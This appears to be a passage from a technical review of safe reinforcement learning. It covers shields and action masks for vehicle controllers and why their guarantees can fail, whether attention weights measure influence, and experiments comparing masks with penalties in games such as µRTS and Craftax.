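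1. Begin with the unsafe states as the dangerous set.
2. Add every state in which, for each action of the controller, the surroundings have a reply that leads into the dangerous set.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The remaining states form an invariant safe set called the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every possible response from the environment keeps the system inside that region.

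In the article's example, a delivery drone flies over a grid with buildings in cells 5A and 5B, and wind can push any move to the north-east. If we consider only moves north and east, cell 4A is dangerous even though the drone has not crashed yet, because a move east hits one building and the wind can turn a move north into a collision with the other. The next two rounds add 3A and 2A to the dangerous cells, because from each the wind can carry the drone into a cell that is already dangerous.

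If the engineer's list of replies is complete, the drone never reaches an unsafe state during or after training. The running time is proportional to the size of the model. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current tools handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Engineers keep models small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

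Sometimes no action is safe whatever the environment does. For instance, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. A shield can then permit an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards.

That condition limits only the risk that the controller cannot avoid after each action, so the total risk over a run can exceed the threshold. In another example from the article, a system makes four decisions. Action A is always safe, action B has a 10% chance of disaster, and ε is 10%. The shield permits B at every step because the controller could always choose A from then on. A policy that chooses B all four times has a 34% chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴), and the shield never intervenes.

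### Monitors from machine-checked proofs

Speed and position vary continuously, so a finite grid only approximates them. A proof about formulas avoids this. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. An expert first writes a deliberately loose controller. It may always brake at rate B, and it may accelerate at rate A if

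x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed and T the longest time between two decisions. The left-hand side adds the distance the train would cover while accelerating for time T, and then the braking distance from its new speed.

The expert then uses a proof assistant to prove that the train never passes e, however often the controller runs. The proof uses the invariant x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, the same condition as in the car example. It must show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies x ≤ e, and that every permitted choice preserves it. A learned policy can then drive the train while a monitor checks the inequality at each decision. If the policy tries to accelerate when the inequality fails, the monitor makes the train brake.

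With the car's numbers, accelerating would need 45.7 metres of clear road, so the monitor would forbid it at 42 metres, as the table does. The guarantee covers every speed and position, and runs of any length. The computer checks the reasoning but not the value of B, so the proof remains mathematically valid even if the real brakes are weaker than B.

### Masks from probabilistic forecasts

Worst-case predictions can be slow to compute and very cautious, so Isele and colleagues base their mask on likely behaviour instead. Their car stands at a junction without signals, where it can wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The program forecasts each approaching vehicle's path, assuming its speed is constant. It allows 2 metres for detection error, plus a margin that widens with time. The researchers fitted this margin to past forecasting errors, with the aim of covering six standard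 deviations. The program also forecasts the car's own path for each acceleration. If the car's region overlaps another vehicle's at any moment before the car completes its turn, the mask forbids that acceleration. If all three are forbidden, the car waits.

The guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance that a value lies k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only a vehicle that comes closer than forecast is dangerous. They then add up the result over all vehicles. At six standard deviations, the bound is 1 in 72 for each vehicle in each manoeuvre. The halving is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption, the one-sided bound is 1/(1 + k²), or 1 in 37 at six standard deviations.

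These bounds are weak for a car that crosses several junctions a day. The true risk is probably much lower, since Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and Isele and colleagues report no collisions while their policies were learning. But that result is experimental, and the proof supports only the bounds. The proof also assumes that other drivers are not adversarial and that each makes only one manoeuvre within the forecast.

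### Masks that a network learns

When nobody can write down the rule or the model, a network can learn the mask from examples. Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, trained a transformer on sequences in which experts had acted safely and used it to filter a learning program's actions. The filter eliminated unsafe steps during training in a small grid world without randomness, but only made them rarer in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the patient's response is partly random. No theorem guarantees that the filter will work in states that differ from the experts' examples.

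*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) relies less on learning and more on logical rules written by a person. Its programs solve puzzles such as Sudoku, in some versions from images of handwritten digits. The rules include a precondition for each action. For example, a 1 may go in a cell only if its row and column contain no other 1. The network learns to turn the image into a list of true and false statements about the board. It assigns probabilities to the possible lists, and the calculation is built so that any list that contradicts the rules, such as one with two numbers in the same cell, gets probability zero. The program selects the most probable list, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions that fail. The network's only feedback is whether a step broke the rules.

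The logic guarantees that the list is consistent and that the mask follows from it, but not that the list matches the board. If the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the mask will be wrong even though it follows from the list. Across 16 tasks, the final share of training episodes with a violation ranged from 0.1% to 6.1% with this mask, while ordinary PPO violated the rules in nearly every episode of most tasks. Violations were more frequent early in training, before the network had learned to read the board. An oracle mask doesn't require this learning because a program computes it from the true rules.

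### Masking, replacement and projection

The two ways of correcting an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it are called replacement, which substitutes any safe action, and projection, which substitutes the nearest one. They differ from masking most clearly when actions are continuous. Suppose the invented car can choose any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s². At 42 metres from the lorry, the look-ahead rule requires it to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder, so the safe range is −5 to −2.5. A continuous mask can stretch or squeeze the whole range onto the safe one, with the formula

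new action = (action − lowest action) × (width of safe range / width of whole range) + lowest safe action

| Method | Policy proposes 1 | Policy proposes −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −5 | −3 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −5 to −2.5 | −3 |
| Projection | −2.5 | −3 |
| Continuous mask | −2.9 | −4.3 |

The continuous mask changes even the safe proposal of −3, because it rescales every action. Krasowski and colleagues, who introduced this formula, also require both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The car does not meet this requirement. The centre of its whole range is −1.5, which is not a safe action, so no range of safe actions can be centred there. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction can make a controller too cautious, and suggest more flexible shapes. Stolz and others (2024) later proposed ray masking. *Safe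 Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) places that work among methods that sample from within the safe set, which generally require the set's shape to be known in advance.

Masking also takes more computation than replacement, because the program must find a reasonably complete set of safe actions at every step. If it can verify only one or two, the policy has little to learn from. With replacement, the program only has to check the proposed action and have one reliable fallback. When time is short and the scene is complicated, Krasowski and colleagues consider a fail-safe replacement the only feasible option. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all the methods were safe, and replacement performed best on average.

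Correcting an action after the agent chooses it complicates learning, because the program must decide which action to credit with the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield executed. Krasowski and colleagues agree that this correctly describes what happened, but warn that it may not suit methods such as policy gradients, which assume that the current policy chose the action.

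A training program can treat projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If projection is part of the environment, the policy observes what happens after each proposal, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If it is part of the policy, the program differentiates through the projection, which takes more computation but lets the updates account directly for how projection changes the proposals. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms that use a stochastic policy and estimate only the value of states, the individual updates are also identical.

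For deterministic policies, it matters whether projection is part of the environment or the policy, because of what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which different proposals are projected to the same action. In the car example, proposals of 2, 1 and 0 all become −2.5 and earn the same reward. If projection is part of the environment, an accurate estimate of the return is flat across these proposals, so the policy gets no signal to brake harder. If projection is part of the policy, its derivative is zero, so the policy again gets no signal. The problem turned out to be worse in the second case, because the derivative is always exactly zero, while an imperfect estimate of the return may still have a slope to follow.

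A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. A proposal of 1 is 3.5 away from the safe range and incurs a penalty of 12.25, while a proposal of 0 incurs 6.25, so training again pushes the policy towards safe proposals. With suitable remedies, projection inside the policy performed as well as or better than projection in the environment on a range of tasks. None of this affects safety, because in both cases the same projection is applied before an action reaches the vehicle.

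### How a guarantee fails

A shield does not protect against a danger that its model omits, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. A mask for a car following a lorry might permit a gap of a few metres because, in its model, both vehicles need 40 metres to stop. If the lorry hits a bridge and stops at once, the car still needs 40 metres and cannot stop in time.

The mask's guarantee also depends on measuring the current state accurately. If a sensor reports a gap of 46 metres when the true gap is 42, the car passes the 45.7-metre test and the mask allows it to accelerate. If it does, it can no longer stop in time. A designer who knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 4 metres can subtract 4 from every reading. This margin does not help if the camera fails to recognise the lorry, and Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield can guarantee correct recognition.

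An accurate model can become wrong when the system changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this with a simple simulated vehicle that steers between ten round obstacles. Its shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, which depends on the vehicle's mass and braking force. Changing both quantities without updating the shield led to collisions, mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield with the new values eliminated the collisions without retraining the policy.

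The hypothetical car would fail in the same way. If worn brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The mask still lists braking as safe at 42 metres from the lorry, but a car that starts braking there hits the lorry at 8 m/s. The researchers could read the new values from the simulator in their experiment, but on a road someone would first have to measure them.

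A rule can also be incomplete, so a safety score can be interpreted only alongside the rule it refers to. In one of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor tasks, the safety rule is that the drone must stay below 3 metres. Their controller obeyed it in every test episode and so counts as 100% safe, but the rule does not cover the floor or the walls. When they added two walls in a further experiment, they had to redesign the base set and retrain the policies.

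Finally, the mask may block every action. This cannot happen inside the safe set if the set is invariant and every other assumption holds, so a mask that blocks everything is evidence that the set was not invariant or that another assumption has failed. The controller still needs a fallback action ready, but the safety proof no longer covers it.

### What strict masks cost

Evidence partly supports the usual objection to strong guarantees, that they make a controller too cautious to be useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages past buildings in a wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. With ε set to zero, the drone flew around the buildings and received a lower final reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, keeping slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and received more reward than with no shield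 or the strict one. But these shields allowed some risk, and collisions during training increased with ε.

Some of the performance lost to masking comes from a poor estimate of what is safe, and engineers can recover that part without accepting more risk. Yun and colleagues compared a standard backup controller with a learned one on a lane-keeping task. The learned controller could rescue the vehicle from more states, which enlarged the invariant safe set. The average sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, and neither version broke the safety rule.

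Adaptive shields become less restrictive by measuring how the vehicle responds as it runs. In a second version of the train example, Feng and colleagues assume that a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking rate that these bounds guarantee. Suppose full braking is a command of −5 m/s², and the initial bounds are 0.7 for θ and 0.5 for φ. The guaranteed braking rate is 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 3 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 4.65 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 43 metres.

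One proof covers all possible values of the bounds, so it does not have to be repeated while the train is running. The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. But the measurements are noisy, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

This design does not solve the problem of worn brakes. The shield replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one, which is correct if θ and φ are constant. If the brakes deteriorate after the shield has tightened their bound based on good performance, the old bound stays in place and is now false. Feng and colleagues do handle changes in the track's slope, by loosening its bound as the train moves away from where it measured the slope. An engineer could loosen the bound on the brakes over time in the same way, but would need to know how fast brakes can wear out.

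## Why an attention weight is not a measure of influence

Unlike a mask's guarantee, an attention weight comes without a proof or a list of assumptions that engineers can check. Some short algebra shows that even in the simplest network, the weight can misstate how much a vehicle affected the decision, although people often read it as a measure of that influence.

### Removing one vehicle from one attention head

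Suppose a controller has a single attention head, and a linear readout turns the head's output into the logit for braking. Each vehicle's value vector then reduces to one number vᵢ, its readout value, which is the braking logit the network would produce if that vehicle had all the attention. With attention weights αᵢ, the logit is

out = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Now delete vehicle i and run the network again, assuming that the other vehicles' attention scores stay fixed. Deleting vehicle i removes a fraction αᵢ of the total that softmax divides by, so every remaining weight is divided by 1 − αᵢ. The other vehicles used to contribute out − αᵢvᵢ, and they now contribute (out − αᵢvᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ). Subtracting the old output gives

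change = (out − αᵢvᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ) − out = αᵢ(out − vᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ)

The change depends on both the weight and how far the vehicle's readout value is from the output. Suppose the lorry, the van and the motorcycle have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and readout values of 1, 3 and −3. The output is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.

| Vehicle removed | Weight | Readout value | Output without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
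| Lorry | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Van | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Motorcycle | 0.1 | −3 | 1.44 | +0.44 |

The lorry has 70% of the attention, but removing it does not change the logit, because the van and the motorcycle, weighted 2 to 1, also average 1. Removing the motorcycle has a much larger effect, although its weight is only a seventh of the lorry's.

The formula is equivalent to αᵢ(rᵢ − vᵢ), where rᵢ is the weighted average of the other vehicles' readout values. A vehicle's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by the difference between its own readout value and the average that replaces it. With only two vehicles, that difference has the same size for both, so the weights rank their influence correctly, but with three or more the ranking can be wrong, as it is here.

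The effects of removing vehicles one at a time also don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing the lorry changes the output by 0 and removing the van changes it by −0.5, but removing both leaves only the motorcycle and lowers the output by 4, to −3. These numbers apply only to braking. The logit for changing lane has its own readout values, so the lorry might affect that logit strongly with the same attention weight.

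The assumption that scores stay fixed holds in a layer like Leurent and Mercat's. The query comes from the car and each key comes from one vehicle's description, so deleting the van cannot change the lorry's score in the same decision. The assumption fails if an earlier layer has mixed the vehicles' information.

The result also depends on what removal means. Setting the lorry's weight to zero without changing the other weights would lower the output by 0.7. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescale the remaining weights, as the formula does, because otherwise the output shrinks towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind involves a choice of what absence means and what to compare with. For traffic, rescaling is the natural choice, because an absent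 vehicle doesn't appear in the list.

### What larger networks add

With several heads, a vehicle has one weight and one readout value per head. Two heads can both attend strongly to the van even if removing it would lower the logit by 0.5 through one head and raise it by 0.5 through the other, leaving the decision unchanged. Averaging the heads' weights does not show this cancellation because the average leaves out the readout values.

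Information can also bypass the attention weights through a residual connection, such as the one that adds the car's own vector back after Leurent and Mercat's attention layer. If the car's own speed contributes 10 to the braking logit through this connection, and the attention layer contributes between −1 and 1, the weights describe only a small part of the calculation.

The attention output can also have no effect on later layers. Suppose the next unit computes max(0, out − 2). The output in the example is 1, so the unit gives 0, and it still gives 0 if any one of the three vehicles is removed. Removing both the lorry and the motorcycle raises the output to 3, and the unit then gives 1.

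In a model with stacked attention layers, the vector in the lorry's position contains information about other vehicles after the first layer. A high weight on that position in the second layer therefore applies to information about the lorry and other vehicles, although a display would still draw a line to the lorry.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights lose their connection with the inputs over successive layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between attention weights and these changes averaged 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10, −0.11 and −0.09 in the next three, and 0.29 in the last.

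### Combining weights across layers

A network with many layers produces too many weights to display, so researchers select or combine them. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, describes studies that show the final layer's weights and others that average over heads or layers. The three usual methods are taking the last layer, summing the layers (or averaging them, which gives the same ranking), and attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced.

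Attention rollout traces information along every path through the network. For each layer, it averages the heads' attention weights into one matrix W, whose rows list how much each position attends to each position in the layer below. It then replaces W with 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of successive layers, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the final position and adds up the results for all the paths.

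A small example shows how much the choice matters. A network has two layers and three positions, one each for the car, the lorry and the van, and the controller reads its decision from the car's position. In the first layer, the car's position attends equally to the lorry's and the van's, the lorry's attends only to the van's, and the van's attends only to itself. In the second layer, the car's position gives an attention weight of 0.9 to the lorry's position and 0.1 to the van's.

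| Method | Car | Lorry | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Average of both layers | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Rollout with a residual share of 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The last-layer method assumes that each position still represents the vehicle it started with, but the lorry's position has taken in information about the van. Summing the weights across layers assumes that every layer matters equally and operates on the original inputs, so it also misses the path from the van through the lorry's position to the car.

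Rollout does count that path, and it ranks the van first. But it assumes that information mixes linearly in proportion to the weights, that the heads are interchangeable, that the feed-forward layers can be ignored, and that the residual connection carries exactly half. Changing that half to 0.8 ranks the lorry first again. Rollout also leaves out the readout values, so the problem in the first table remains. It gives one map for the whole decision, not separate maps for braking and changing lane. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) makes the same criticism for image classifiers, and adds that averaging blurs the differences between heads.

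In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, rollout correlated much better with the blanking test than raw weights did, at 0.71 against 0.29 for the last layer. But when they compared both methods with input gradients on a second model, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema did not test rollout on any benchmark that defines relevance independently of the network.

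Abnar and Zuidema also warn that attention rollout favours the earliest inputs in transformers with a causal mask. Su and colleagues' traffic-signal controller is such a transformer, so an uncorrected rollout map could overstate the influence of old observations.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing were the first to test attention weights systematically. By the late 2010s it was common to colour the words of a text by their attention weights and present the result as the reason for a classification. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

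They tested text classification, question answering and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their networks were recurrent and read the text in both directions, so the vector for each word also carried information about its neighbours. To check the first property, they ranked words by attention and by gradients, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the gradient ranking with one based on the effect of deleting each word, the average ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

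For the second property, they shuffled the weights of trained networks while holding everything else fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative film review, the network had attended to the word "waste", but it gave the same prediction when they moved the attention to "was".

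In its strongest form, their argument is that if two very different pictures go with the same output, neither picture alone justifies the claim that the network decided as it did because of the highlighted words. In the lorry example, weights of 0, 2/3 and 1/3 also give an output of 1, so someone could draw a picture in which the lorry receives no attention and the braking logit is the same.

Serrano and Smith asked more narrowly whether attention weights rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs. Their text classifiers had five or ten possible answers. In one test, they removed the item with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and reran only the final classification layer. The decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. Redundancy partly explains this result, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.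 Similarly, a car with a lorry and a queue of stationary traffic ahead of it would keep braking if either disappeared.

Their second test allows for redundancy by removing items in order of ranked importance until the decision changes. If attention weights ranked importance well, few removals would be needed. For 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half the test cases. For all 16, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In attention's favour, the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, and where it had less, the two items' weights tended to be close.

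Both studies found that attention weights are a better guide to influence when the network has not already mixed its inputs. When Jain and Wallace encoded each word separately, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. In Serrano and Smith's tests without any mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better, although multiplying the two often worked better still. A driving controller with a single attention layer over separately described vehicles resembles these simpler networks, so the worst results from recurrent text classifiers probably overstate the problem for it. Those results are still a fair warning about a controller with several layers.

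### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and never showed that any network would produce them by itself. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number can reach that number through many different weightings, so finding another one is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one explanation, and that the existence of others doesn't make it false.

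They proposed four tests, using recurrent networks for classification with two possible answers:

1. **Uniform weights.** They forced the network to attend equally to every word. On two sets of news texts this cost less than 0.01 in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Attention was doing almost nothing there, so these texts could not settle the dispute. On hospital notes about diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
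2. **Random seeds.** They trained the same network repeatedly from different starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For short film reviews it was fairly stable. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes altered weights on those texts less surprising.
3. **Weights as a guide.** They gave the trained network's weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately, and measured whether it classified better.
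4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this required one set of parameters to work for every text.

The adversary matched the original network's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the adversary's weights as guides too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 score with each kind of guide:

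| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This is the best evidence in favor of attention. The original weights helped a different network on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four, so the weights a network learns are far from arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights point to words that are useful for the task, not whether the original network's decision depended on them. A driving controller could attend to every dangerous vehicle, making its weights an excellent guide for another program, while its own later layers used almost none of that information.

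Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves said that the adversary's success should concern anyone looking for the one true explanation of a decision. It is unclear how far this result generalises. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and sentence inference, but the method did not produce different weights. Attention may be more tightly constrained in those tasks, or the method may just be weak.

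Other researchers tried to make the weights more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, attributed unfaithful weights to drift between a word and the vector in its position, and reported that training the network to keep the two close made attention a better explanation. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained attention to match words people had marked as relevant, which improved both faithfulness and accuracy. Both results suggest that faithfulness depends on the particular trained network, so a finding about one controller may not hold for another.

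### Whether a weight can be a cause

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second while the other relevant causes stay the same. A change of this kind is called a surgical intervention. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can intervene surgically on attention weights, because the earlier layers that produce the weights also affect the output in other ways. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot give causal explanations, though they may give non-causal ones, such as mathematical explanations. They criticize the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith for this reason, and they agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that detaching the weights from the rest of the trained network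 makes such an experiment less meaningful.

The argument is strong against simply reading the weights. When the lorry slows down, the change in speed alters both its key and its value, so the weight and the content change at the same time, and we cannot tell from watching them which one made the car brake.

A programmer can overwrite one attention weight while holding every other input to the later layers fixed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* treats systematic changes to a network's internal parts as the way to build a causal account of it. Overwriting a weight shows how the later layers would respond to a different value, but it may put the network in a state that no real scene would produce. Deleting a vehicle from the scene avoids this problem if the edited scene is realistic, because all the weights then adjust as they would on the road. This second experiment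 supports a causal claim about the vehicle without using its attention weight as evidence.

### Influence in the wrong direction

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a vehicle counted for or against the chosen action. For example, a car may brake for a lorry while most of its attention is on a van close behind, which is a reason not to brake hard. Someone looking at the weights could wrongly conclude that the car braked because of the van.

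Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest explanation score counts against the model's answer. They removed that input and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as it should if the input had supported the answer. They counted a rise as a violation. They tested nine explanation methods on six kinds of task involving text and images.

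Raw attention failed on 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight reduced the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Part of the improvement comes from the gradient's sign. Adding more layers made nearly every method worse.

The test ignores the size of the effect. Removing an input that hardly matters may slightly raise or lower confidence, and any rise counts as a violation. Some of the 40% may therefore be inputs with high weights and almost no influence, which would be a different fault in the explanation.

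Multiplying each weight by its gradient does not solve the earlier problem either. In the lorry example, the gradient with respect to each weight is the readout value, so the products are 0.7 for the lorry, 0.6 for the van and −0.3 for the motorcycle. The signs for the van and the motorcycle are right, but the lorry still ranks first, although removing it has no effect. This is because the product measures each vehicle against a readout of zero, whereas removal measures it against the other vehicles.

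### Where recent reviews leave the dispute

Much of the later literature has settled on the compromise that attention may be an explanation without being the only one, a view that Ayyar and colleagues endorse. This is not a consensus, although *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper that relies on attention maps, calls it one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and it proposes to shift attention inside language models and check whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

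Ayyar and colleagues suggest that explanations that aren't strictly faithful may still give users valuable insights. That compromise is easier to accept where nobody can get hurt. A safety engineer who wants to know why a car braked needs a faithful explanation.

Sarpong and Commey's review weakens one of the critics' arguments, that attention disagrees with other explanation methods. It cites a comparison of six methods for scoring inputs in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the alternatives disagree that much among themselves, attention's disagreement with any one of them proves little. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and replied that, in their experiments, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Even without those correlations, the removal formula shows that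 a single head's weights don't measure influence.

### Influence on an action and influence on the outcome

The text classifiers in this dispute give one answer per input, but a controller's action changes what it observes next. A vehicle's influence on one action can therefore differ greatly from its influence on how the run ends.

Take the car at 20 m/s again, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s² and a new decision every 0.2 seconds. Suppose that hiding the lorry from the controller for a single decision changes its action from braking to holding speed, and that it brakes fully from the next decision on. The influence on the action is the same wherever this happens:

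| Distance to the stationary lorry | Brakes at once | Brakes one decision later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | stops 60 m short | stops 56 m short |
| 42 m | stops 2 m short | hits the lorry at about 4.5 m/s |

Later decisions make up for the lapse at 100 metres, but nothing can make up for it at 42 metres. A removal test on one decision would give the same score in both cases, and so would an attention weight that perfectly measured influence on the action.

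Small influences can also accumulate. Suppose the motorcycle's presence makes the car accelerate 0.1 m/s² less. The difference is negligible in any one decision, but after ten seconds the car is 1 m/s slower and 5 metres further back than it would otherwise be, which may determine whether it fits into a gap in the next lane.

To measure how much a lorry influences the outcome, a researcher has to run the whole scenario twice from the same start, first with the lorry visible to the controller and then without it, and compare the returns. For the second run, the researcher can either hide the lorry from the controller or delete it from the road. If the lorry is only hidden, the car may still crash into it, and the comparison measures how much the controller's information about the lorry matters. Deleting it measures how much the lorry itself matters, since the car can no longer hit it and the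 drivers around it also behave differently.

This also affects how investigators should read a recording after a crash. In the broken-down lorry example, the collision was unavoidable well before the last decision, so even perfectly faithful weights from that decision would explain only a choice that could no longer prevent the crash.

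## Experiments that add, remove or replace the mask

While a mask is active, forbidden actions have zero probability, so researchers cannot tell from the controller's behaviour whether the network has learned to avoid them. To find out, they have trained controllers without a mask, switched the mask off after training, or replaced it with one that a network predicts. Most of these experiments use games, and the rest use simulators.

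### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón were, by their own account, the first to measure how masking performs as the number of invalid actions grows. They used µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each harvest and each delivery earns a reward of 1, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. For each order, the program picks a square on the map, an action for the unit there and several details of that action. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map, but one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

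The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds per condition. Some had a mask on the choice of unit and attack target. Others had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table shows the average return over the last ten games, using the most successful penalty on each map for the agents without a mask.

| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training | Naive masking |
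|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map, although they took about twice as long to do so on the largest as on the smallest. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and only if they were mild. A penalty of 1 produced a return of 0 even there. By the end of training on the 10×10 map, agents with that penalty had learned not to select any invalid units, but they earned no reward.

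Reboul and colleagues argue that penalties have worked poorly because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with noisy rewards. This can't be the whole explanation here, because agents with a penalty of 0 failed too. All the unmasked agents found their first reward within the first 4% of training, but they probably found too few rewards to learn from.

Naive masking, which applies the mask when the agent acts but not when it learns, did surprisingly well. On the smallest map, the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources. But on the largest map, the agent trained with naive masking needed 49% of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 18% for correct masking. An agent trained with an incorrect gradient can evidently still solve an easy task, so a good final score does not show that the masking code is correct.

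The mask in this experiment was also incomplete, because it covered units and targets but not the other details of an order. Agents could still give invalid orders, such as harvesting in a direction with nothing to harvest. A return of 40 is therefore not evidence that they gave only valid orders.

### Suppression over a longer training run

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their theory of suppression, which holds that training without a mask makes a useful action improbable before the agent needs it. They used Craftax, a smaller version called Craftax-Classic, and MiniHack Corridor-5, where a character must open doors to reach a staircase. During training, they logged the probability the network gave an action in states where that action was valid, including the first time each such state appeared.

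An untrained network gives each of Craftax's 43 actions a probability of about 0.023. Without a mask, the probability that an agent on a staircase would descend it fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, this probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

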